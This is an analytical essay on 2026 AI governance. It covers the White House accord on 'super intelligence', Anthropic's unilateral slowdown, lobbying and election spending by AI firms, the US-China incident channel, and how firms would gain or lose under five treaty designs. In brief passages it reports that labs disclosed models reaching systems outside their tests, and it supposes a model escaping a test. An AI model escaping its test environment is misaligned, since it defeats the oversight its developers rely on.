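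Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, after a lunch for technology executives. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four things that companies with frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release
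2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this.

The six companies came from both camps. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had called for regulation, and Meta and Nvidia had argued against it. Musk signed for xAI, the sixth company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

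The accord created no legal duties, carried no penalties and, at first, set no deadlines. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", whereas Sacks treated it as a finished job.

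Its third commitment looks most like what the closed labs had wanted, but it is much weaker. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the company chooses both the controls and the auditor. Even if the auditor finds serious problems, nobody outside the company can delay the model. Under Hassabis's plan, one body would have tested every company's models in the same way, and the government could eventually have kept failing models off the market.

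In early October, Trump created a task force to manage AI policy. Part of its job was to reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) called "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), on December 3 the task force's leaders and the six companies set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, but the accord remained nonbinding. The companies have until December 31 to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

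Three major proposals in Congress would go much further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

### Anthropic acts alone

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic would begin to follow these principles without waiting for a law or for its competitors.

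Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Smaller-scale research continues. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay.

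These steps are better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than its earlier statements were. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would not usually take on the burden first and leave them free to catch up. Outsiders can't easily judge how much Anthropic lost, though. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That figure measures the benefit to the world, which could be tiny even if Anthropic lost a lot of revenue.

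Anthropic could also gain commercially from acting first. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, and that competitors became more interested in a practice once they heard they had lost a candidate over it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may value a reputation for caution. So the steps don't prove that Anthropic is acting against its interests, but they make it less likely that its calls for regulation are only a tactic.

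### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over a regulator that its rules serve them instead of the public. In an October 2025 post on X, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by using fear to get rules that would hurt startups. Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang made a similar argument to Trump a year later.

The charge is plausible for the reason Kennard's model suggests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security staff and engineers they would need to get a model certified. Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder.

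The labs reply that their proposals would not burden small companies. In a company statement about a week after Sacks's post, Amodei pointed to a California safety law that Anthropic had supported. The law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller developers. The three labs' 2026 plans likewise cover only the most powerful models. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation for years despite accusations of regulatory capture.

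This answers the complaint about startups fairly well, but Meta and SpaceX are rich companies, and rules for frontier models would apply to them while they are still trying to catch up. A limit on the pace of development could hurt them more than the cost of testing, because it might keep them behind. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but Zuckerberg could reasonably reply that Meta had less of an advantage to preserve.

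A regulator's design affects its risk of capture. Hassabis's body would have depended on funding from the companies it tested, which he argued was probably necessary to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale tests. Amodei's federal agency would have depended less on the leading labs, though it would have needed experts, many of whom work there. The accord, which the critics chose instead, is even more vulnerable to capture because each company selects its own auditor and the companies whose conduct is in question develop the standards.

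### What the two sides spent

Lobbying reports show that OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and that Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in previous years. The figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a summary of Financial Times reporting.

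*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other big technology company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington.

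These totals are a poor measure of how hard each company pushed for or against AI rules. Meta also lobbies on social media and privacy, and all of these companies care about data centers and government contracts. If the accounts of September are right, the year's most effective lobbying was a few conversations with the president that cost almost nothing.

The growth in spending is a problem for Kennard's model, in which firms that would gain from a rule spend almost nothing when the policymaker is hostile to it. OpenAI and Anthropic spent more under a president who opposed new rules. One explanation is that the model has a single policymaker, while the labs could also lobby Congress and the officials who disagreed with Sacks. Another is that the labs spent some of the money to prevent rules they disliked.

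The split is clearer in campaign spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections, spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
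| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through an affiliated nonprofit |
| Spent on the New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. Public First's campaign spending therefore can't simply be counted as Anthropic's. The totals also leave out state elections, for which Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025.

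Brockman's donations complicate OpenAI's position. Its head of global affairs wrote in September that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would continue to support state safety laws. At the same time, Brockman, who later signed the accord for OpenAI, was one of the largest donors to a network that wanted to override state laws and keep regulation light. He gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say it has only one policy, but a member of Congress who hears from both the company and the network might still doubt how hard OpenAI would push for a strict law.

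The New York race was the most expensive contest between the networks. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law, and the two sides spent more than $20 million on his run for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June despite Public First's larger budget. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not give Leading the Future a clear opponent of regulation.

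After that, both networks avoided close races. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge this was because AI had become so unpopular. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Voters in the same elections rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

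### Two ways to read the outcome

On one reading, the split helped put regulation on the agenda. Three leading labs said publicly that frontier models needed outside testing, which made it hard to claim that testing was impossible or that only people who didn't understand AI wanted it. Officials such as Wiles and Bessent could cite the companies that knew the technology best. Four days after the press reported that Trump wanted to leave AI alone, he signed a document that called for outside auditors.

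Zuckerberg's role supports this reading. He opposed a regulator, yet he drafted commitments and persuaded other companies to accept them. Meckling would call this hedging. Zuckerberg would have had less reason to do it if the whole industry had agreed that nothing needed to change.

The companies' disagreement was one of several pressures on the White House, which might have faced demands for rules even if the industry had been united. The government had already restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer because of cybersecurity fears. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents in which models had reached systems outside their tests, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the danger to humanity. Elections were weeks away, and the public disliked AI.

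On the other reading, the split let opponents reduce the result to what everyone could sign. The options got weaker at every stage. In the summer, Amodei proposed a federal agency that could block a release. By early September, the White House was considering only bodies that the industry would run. By the end of the month, it had settled for promises that each company would carry out itself. Constantin describes this as a pattern in which Washington proposes a binding review, hears from the industry, and ends up with a voluntary one.

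The accord resembles the Cartagena Protocol in this respect. Its commitments were demanding mainly for companies without safety teams or outside evaluators, and the leading labs already had both. Meta and Nvidia accepted more oversight than before but avoided a common regulator and a common pace, which they had fought hardest. Anthropic's signature also helped Trump, who said the executives had "a lot of commonality" and could cite the accord as evidence that the industry was able to govern itself.

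The second reading better explains the content of the accord, though the first helps explain why there was an accord at all. Three supporters of regulation, including two of the richest AI labs in the world, could not get the standards body past three opponents who had the president's attention. The opponents did not have to persuade the rest of the industry, Congress or the officials who disagreed with them.

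Unlike DuPont in 1986, AI companies in 2026 also faced no credible threat of national rules. Meta and Nvidia had little reason to expect a binding AI law that autumn. The labs' support made regulation look more practical, but only Congress, the courts or the president could make it look likely. The president had told the companies to police themselves.

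## Whether firms in different countries divide along the same lines

A treaty needs the consent of several governments, and each listens mainly to its own companies. So in every country that could wreck the agreement, either some firms must stand to gain from it or the firms must be too weak to stop it. The ozone treaty took several years to meet this condition. China and India stayed out at first because their manufacturers were only starting to mass-produce refrigerators and had no substitutes for CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed on a fund to help poorer countries convert their factories.

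Terms that please firms in one country often hurt firms in another. In the invented example, the leading American lab preferred an international rule because it stopped foreign developers from gaining customers. Those developers would resist the rule for the same reason.

Only a few governments are decisive for a limit on AI training. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A limit that left out either country would miss one of the two main places where companies build frontier models. The Netherlands and Taiwan also matter because their companies ASML and TSMC supply almost everyone else.

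### American firms and a club without China

Several of the American labs that favor rules want the United States to set them. France invited AI executives to the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains in June 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attended a closed lunch with the G7 leaders on June 17 and called for a US-led coalition on AI standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

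A source told CNBC that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed cooperation, excluding China, on access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", which is hard to reconcile with excluding China. Only OpenAI briefed reporters on the lunch, so the account of Amodei's remarks rests on one unnamed person. But it fits what Anthropic was publishing at the time. In a May policy paper, Anthropic set out what would keep America ahead and called export controls on chips "incredibly successful". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June essay in which Amodei presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, protected from autocracies by supply chains and export controls.

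A club of this kind differs from a treaty that binds China. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with outsiders, but any country could end the restrictions on itself by accepting the rules. A club that excludes China by name doesn't give it that option, so China remains a competitor that has fewer chips but isn't bound by the rules. Members may adopt common standards, but they can't safely slow down much if they think China will use the time to catch up.

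The club would suit an American lab better than a treaty would. Under the club, the lab would keep its customers in allied countries and its Chinese rivals would stay short of processors, while a treaty might limit the lab's own training. Nvidia would lose Chinese sales under the club, and possibly sales everywhere under a treaty. A lab's support for "international rules" therefore doesn't reveal much unless the lab says which countries the rules would cover.

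The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, governance can't be limited to one coalition. It calls for a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems. This is a good objection to the coalition as a final arrangement but a weaker one to it as a first step, because a group of democracies could work out tests and inspections that other countries later adopt.

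The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but did not create the coalition. Their AI discussions centered on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. According to PYMNTS, European worries about an American "kill switch" had increased because of the order that made Anthropic suspend Fable and Mythos five days before the lunch. Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada reportedly accepted that the United States could lead on standards, but other governments had just seen that depending on it could mean losing access to AI systems.

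The United States and China were also gathering partners separately. By the end of June, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. Neither group asks the United States and China to accept the same limits.

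### Amodei's terms for including China

By September, Amodei wanted China involved. The third step of his pacing plan called for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with close attention to whether anyone could verify compliance. In his November essay, he wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

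A week later, Amodei discussed a pause more openly. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support one only if it were global, verifiable and included China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred a mix of national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation.

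Almost any government would set two of these conditions, Chinese participation and verification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others. The Council, an American think tank, doubts that governments could build such a system in time.

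The condition on export controls is the most likely to deter China. China would have to accept limits on its labs while the United States kept the controls that hold those labs back. In his September essay, Amodei reassured American readers that coordinated pacing would preserve the country's lead in AI, which Chinese officials could read as a reason to refuse. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it would also make Chinese leaders less willing to depend on American promises.

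Amodei supported chip controls long before these proposals. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he counted three to five American companies near the frontier and one Chinese company, DeepSeek, and said DeepSeek's progress made the controls more important. He has since added an offer to coordinate while still supporting the controls, so his position on China has changed less than a comparison of June with December suggests.

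A company can safely endorse a freeze it expects never to happen. If China refuses, Anthropic keeps selling models and has a reputation for caution. Anthropic delayed its own training in November, which makes this cynical reading less likely, but that delay was shorter than the freeze would be. A better test would be whether Anthropic would trade some export controls for inspections it considered reliable.

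### What Chinese companies want

Little evidence exists about Chinese companies' views on a treaty, and most of it comes from what they have bought, sold and signed. The clearest complaint from the model developers among them is about chips.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A treaty that offered better chips in exchange for inspections could greatly benefit DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. It would hurt Huawei, because export controls keep its strongest competitor out of its home market. Alibaba would gain as a model developer and cloud provider but might lose some sales of its own chips.

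The Chinese government has recently tended to favor its chipmakers. It has discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20, and the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that it had also encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed and delayed the model, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training. A deal built on chip sales might therefore appeal more to Chinese labs than to the officials who would have to sign it.

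Some Chinese companies have made the same kind of safety promises as American ones. Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu were among 17 companies that made similar commitments through a Chinese industry alliance with close ties to the government. Neither set of promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. And when a company signs at the request of a state-backed alliance, its signature doesn't show what it would choose on its own.

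The American dispute over open weights has no close equivalent in China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have all won users abroad by publishing weights, although Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. No large Chinese developer both keeps its models closed and publicly demands strict testing, as Anthropic does. If a treaty restricted open weights, American negotiators could expect support from some labs at home, but Chinese negotiators would find almost none.

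### The dispute over distillation

Chinese and American developers clash most directly over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This saves much of the expense of producing good training data. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

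The American government then took up the complaint. On September 8, 2026, three security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

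This dispute only partly divides firms by country. Nvidia also defended the technique in its July letter. American firms that build on open models benefit when the technique spreads and improves those models. A treaty banning it would protect the closed labs but harm Chinese developers and some American ones.

People also disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

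If the official is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and American labs could slow down without losing their lead as quickly as they fear. The online essay *America First* raises the related possibility that the United States could pace AI development by itself because no other country can produce a frontier model. But a successful crackdown on distillation would weaken this argument. Chinese labs might fall further behind at first, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow them.

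### Firms under party control

Business-conflict theory assumes that companies can press a government to change its policy. In China, the Communist Party has shown that it can punish even the largest company for trying. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. The regulators then stopped the public share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due to take place. It would have been the largest offering in history. In April 2021, Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.

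Chinese firms still influence policy, though mostly before the leadership has committed to a position. Kennedy (2005), in *The Business of Lobbying in China*, studied the steel, consumer electronics and software industries and found that companies regularly lobbied officials, often in ways that depended on the structure of their industry. AI companies seem to have had some success too. In April 2023, regulators proposed that providers of generative AI guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules that July required only effective measures to improve it, and exempted services not offered to the public. Regulators had their own reasons to help the industry, so lobbying may explain only part of the change.

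Companies can also ignore rules that they could not prevent. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, were rising again. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government had accepted the ban, but some foam factories found it cheaper to break it. Frontier AI labs are fewer and easier to watch than foam factories, but a lab could still hide a training run if local officials wanted the investment.

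The theory therefore applies less strongly to China. Firms and the agencies that support them can shape a proposal, and firms can evade a rule, but none of them could publicly fight a treaty that Xi Jinping had decided to sign. This makes ratification easier than in the United States, where 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty. For the same reason, a quarrel between DeepSeek and Huawei would be a poor guide to whether China will agree. Foreign observers would learn more from what the party leadership says about the risks of AI and about accepting inspectors.

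### Europe

Europe has no frontier AI lab, so it lacks the kind of company that leads calls for strict rules in America. Its AI firms have mostly pushed for lighter rules. During the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied for this position. The Act kept the duties but gave open-source models lighter ones, unless they were powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk.

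In July 2025, Mistral joined ASML, Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and other large European companies in asking the European Commission to delay the main parts of the AI Act for two years. The head of Siemens didn't sign because he thought the request was too weak. Later that month, Mistral signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. This is consistent with hedging, since Mistral may have wanted a delay but also wanted to look reliable to customers if none came.

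Industrial companies won much of what they wanted. Tanner and colleagues report that a 2026 amendment deferred the Act's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months. Those duties affect companies that use AI in products and in decisions such as hiring. The amendment didn't defer the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. European industry therefore fought hardest over rules that an agreement on frontier training would barely affect.

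Such an agreement could help Mistral if it restricted only the largest models and gave smaller developers time to catch up. A US-led club would appeal less to Mistral, which markets itself as an alternative to American suppliers. ASML would sell fewer machines under a limit on computing power, but it owns a stake in Mistral and so could also benefit if the agreement helped Mistral.

The table shows who might gain or lose in each place from a treaty that limited the size of training runs.

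| | Might gain | Might lose | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closed labs, if the limit also binds Chinese rivals | Nvidia, and developers trying to catch up | The president or 34 senators |
| China | Model developers, if they get better chips in return | Huawei, if foreign chips return | The party leadership |
| European Union | Mistral, if the limit affects only larger models | ASML | Governments, above all the Dutch, who license ASML's exports |

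The companies that could gain from a treaty want different things from it. American labs want one that binds Chinese developers and keeps the chip controls. Chinese developers would gain mainly if those controls ended, and Mistral would gain if the limit slowed the American labs. Negotiators would have to find a text acceptable to all of them, or rely on governments to overrule the companies it disappointed.

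### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China reached an agreement about AI in September 2026. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents affecting national security when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Bessent wanted more transparency between what he called the first and second AI powers. Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both sides announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

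The U.S. and Chinese governments left most details of their agreement open. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The governments also used different terms in public. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

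On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). It is a channel for talks, not a substantive agreement. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

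The split among American firms probably explains little of this. Bessent made his proposal eight days after Amodei called for a slowdown, and he was among the officials who wanted stronger oversight, so the labs' warnings may have helped him. But the channel placed no burden on companies, and neither side of the industry had a reason to fight it. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the negotiators kept the talks off chip export controls, which bitterly divided American companies.

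Governments had also reached modest agreements before any American lab asked for a slowdown. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shared danger seems to be enough for agreements like these. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts saw room to cooperate on common weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the accusations of AI theft.

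### When states are rivals

The channel fits a broader objection to business-conflict theory, that rivalry between states matters more than what firms want. Many officials believe that AI will give countries military power, which CFCs never did. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how many American policymakers came to believe that the first country to reach human-level AI would win the competition. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. If that view prevails, whether Anthropic and Nvidia agree will have little effect on international agreements.

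The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests that companies can still influence a treaty when security is at stake. The convention lets inspectors into ordinary chemical plants and restricts trade with countries that stay out. American chemical companies helped design the inspections. Their trade association then lobbied for ratification and warned that staying out could cost up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, and three months later it turned against a climate treaty like Kyoto.

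In 2001, by contrast, the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. American drug companies had opposed routine visits because they feared inspectors would expose their trade secrets. But the government also doubted that inspectors would catch cheaters and wanted to protect its own research on defenses against biological weapons, so it might have rejected the plan even if the companies had supported it.

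Neither case involved a rivalry as intense as the one over AI. The Cold War was over, and the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons. These examples suggest that companies have the most influence once their government has concluded it can do without an advantage. In late 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing had shown it was ready to give up an advantage in AI.

Companies also encourage some of the rivalry. Firms that oppose regulation warn that it would hand the lead to China, and Anthropic, which favors regulation, has argued for years that America must stay ahead. Officials who hear the same warning from both camps have little reason to doubt it. Disputes over testing and open weights make the American industry look more divided than it is on staying ahead of China, the question that matters most for a treaty between the two countries.

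## Which splits would favor which kinds of treaty

A treaty on AI could require as little as a warning after an accident or as much as inspectors in every large data center, and companies would take different sides on each version. Most proposals fall under five designs: shared incident reporting, common testing before release, limits on publishing weights, caps on computing power, and a coordinated limit on the pace of development. The last four would be substantive agreements, but incident reporting alone would not, because it neither limits nor inspects AI development.

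### Incident reporting

Under this design, each government would tell the others when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. The nearest precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It requires a state to report radiation that could cross its borders but doesn't regulate how anyone builds a reactor.

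Closed-model labs would gain a little from a treaty that required incident reports. Huamani reports that OpenAI wants "clear incident-reporting rules" in federal law, and Amodei wants evaluators based inside each lab to report incidents. A lab that discloses its failures looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, and requiring every lab to report would remove that disadvantage. Cloud providers might have to report on their customers. Open-weight developers would have less to report, because they can't see how their models are used on other people's machines.

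The agreement could not work without the labs. Chatham House (2026), a London think tank, points out that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. Radiation from Chernobyl set off detectors in Sweden before the Soviet government admitted the accident, but a model that escapes from a test may leave traces only in the company's own records. No group of firms has much reason to fight this design, so it doesn't depend on a split in the industry.

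### Testing before release

Governments could agree on which dangerous abilities to test for and accept one another's results. A 1958 United Nations agreement on vehicles works this way. When one member approves a headlamp or a brake under a shared regulation, the other members that apply the regulation accept the approval, so carmakers don't have to repeat the test. The United States never joined and lets carmakers certify their own vehicles, much as the White House Accord lets AI companies choose their own auditors.

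The closed labs would gain from a single test because they could pass it more easily than most competitors. Open-weight developers would want to know whether testers plan to remove a model's safeguards before testing it. Chipmakers would lose very little, so Nvidia's chip sales don't fully explain Huang's lobbying against a standards body. Part of the reason may be that Nvidia also publishes models.

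Testing requires developers to hand over unreleased models, and most of the leading American labs say they are willing. China is a bigger obstacle. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Each government could test its own companies' models and share only the results, but then each would have to trust the other's testers.

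### Limits on publishing weights

A treaty could forbid developers from publishing the weights of models that fail certain safety tests. This would resemble the Cartagena Protocol's consent rule for genetically modified seeds. Seeds can reproduce and anyone can copy published weights, so in both cases the decision to allow release has to come first.

Closed labs would gain customers from a ban on open-weight releases, although none of the three leading closed labs publicly asks for one. Open-weight developers would lose their main attraction. Cloud providers would host fewer open models but could sell more access to closed ones.

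The opponents have a lot of blocking power. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and China could stay out of the treaty, as most big grain exporters stayed out of the Cartagena Protocol. Governments would also need help from the websites that distribute models, and Nvidia is buying the largest of them, Hugging Face.

### Limits on computing power or pace

A compute cap would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an inspection agency backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that only a few facilities can make them. But the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, and a cap on AI training would have to bind the two countries leading in AI.

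A limit on pace would restrict how fast models improve. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests making labs spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another option would bar labs from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check compliance. The proposals are for American law, but the group considers them promising for an international agreement too.

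The closest precedent for a limit on pace is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy largely stopped building battleships for ten years and fixed the relative sizes of their fleets. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China could similarly object to a freeze that kept American labs ahead. Anthropic has argued that tighter chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

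The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 reduced shipyards' orders. When governments met in Geneva in 1927 to extend its limits to smaller ships, three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend. The talks failed, though a British-American dispute over cruisers probably mattered far more than Shearer did. Chipmakers are in a similar position today, since a treaty limiting AI could reduce their orders. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a suggestion by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the AI labs' warnings about cyberattacks also serve as a sales pitch.

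A limit on the pace of AI development would need every frontier lab to comply, including the Chinese ones, since any lab that ignored it would overtake the rest.

### Gains and losses compared

In the table, S means that a mark is based mainly on what firms have said or signed, and I means that it is inferred from how they earn money.

| Agreement | Closed-model labs | Open-weight developers | Cloud providers | Chipmakers |
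|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Gain (S): competitors must disclose too | Mixed (I): few duties, but reports may name their models | Mixed (I): earlier warnings, but less privacy for customers | Mixed (I): no direct cost, but alarming reports could lead to limits |
| Common testing | Gain (S): the three leaders asked for outside tests | Mixed (S): their July letter backs evaluation, but Meta fought a common tester | Mixed (S): Microsoft likes outside evaluators, but not control by a few labs | Mixed (I): tests use chips, but delays could slow orders |
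| Limits on publishing weights | Gain (I): fewer cheap competitors | Loss (S): they could not publish their best models | Mixed (I): fewer open models to host, more closed ones to sell | Loss (S): Nvidia led the letter against early restrictions |
| Cap on computing power | Mixed (I): rivals can't outspend them, but they can't train larger models | Mixed (I): the leaders stop pulling away, but catching up gets harder | Mixed (I): existing machines earn more, but expansion slows | Loss (I): they sell fewer chips |
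| Limit on pace | Gain (S): they can slow down and keep their lead | Mixed (S): Zuckerberg opposes it, Musk backs it | Mixed (S): Microsoft welcomes pacing, but demand would grow more slowly | Loss (S): Huang opposes it, and racing labs buy more chips |

Some of the S marks are weak. Those for cloud providers are based only on Microsoft, and a lab can praise a slowdown that it doesn't expect to happen. The whole row for computing power is inferred, because companies have argued mainly about export controls and pace. Labs' statements about weights also conflict with their interests, since OpenAI and Google signed the July letter even though limits would probably bring them customers.

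Chipmakers don't clearly gain from any of the five kinds of treaty. Cloud providers are mixed on all of them, so the details of a treaty could probably change their position more easily than anyone else's.

### A verified cap on computing power

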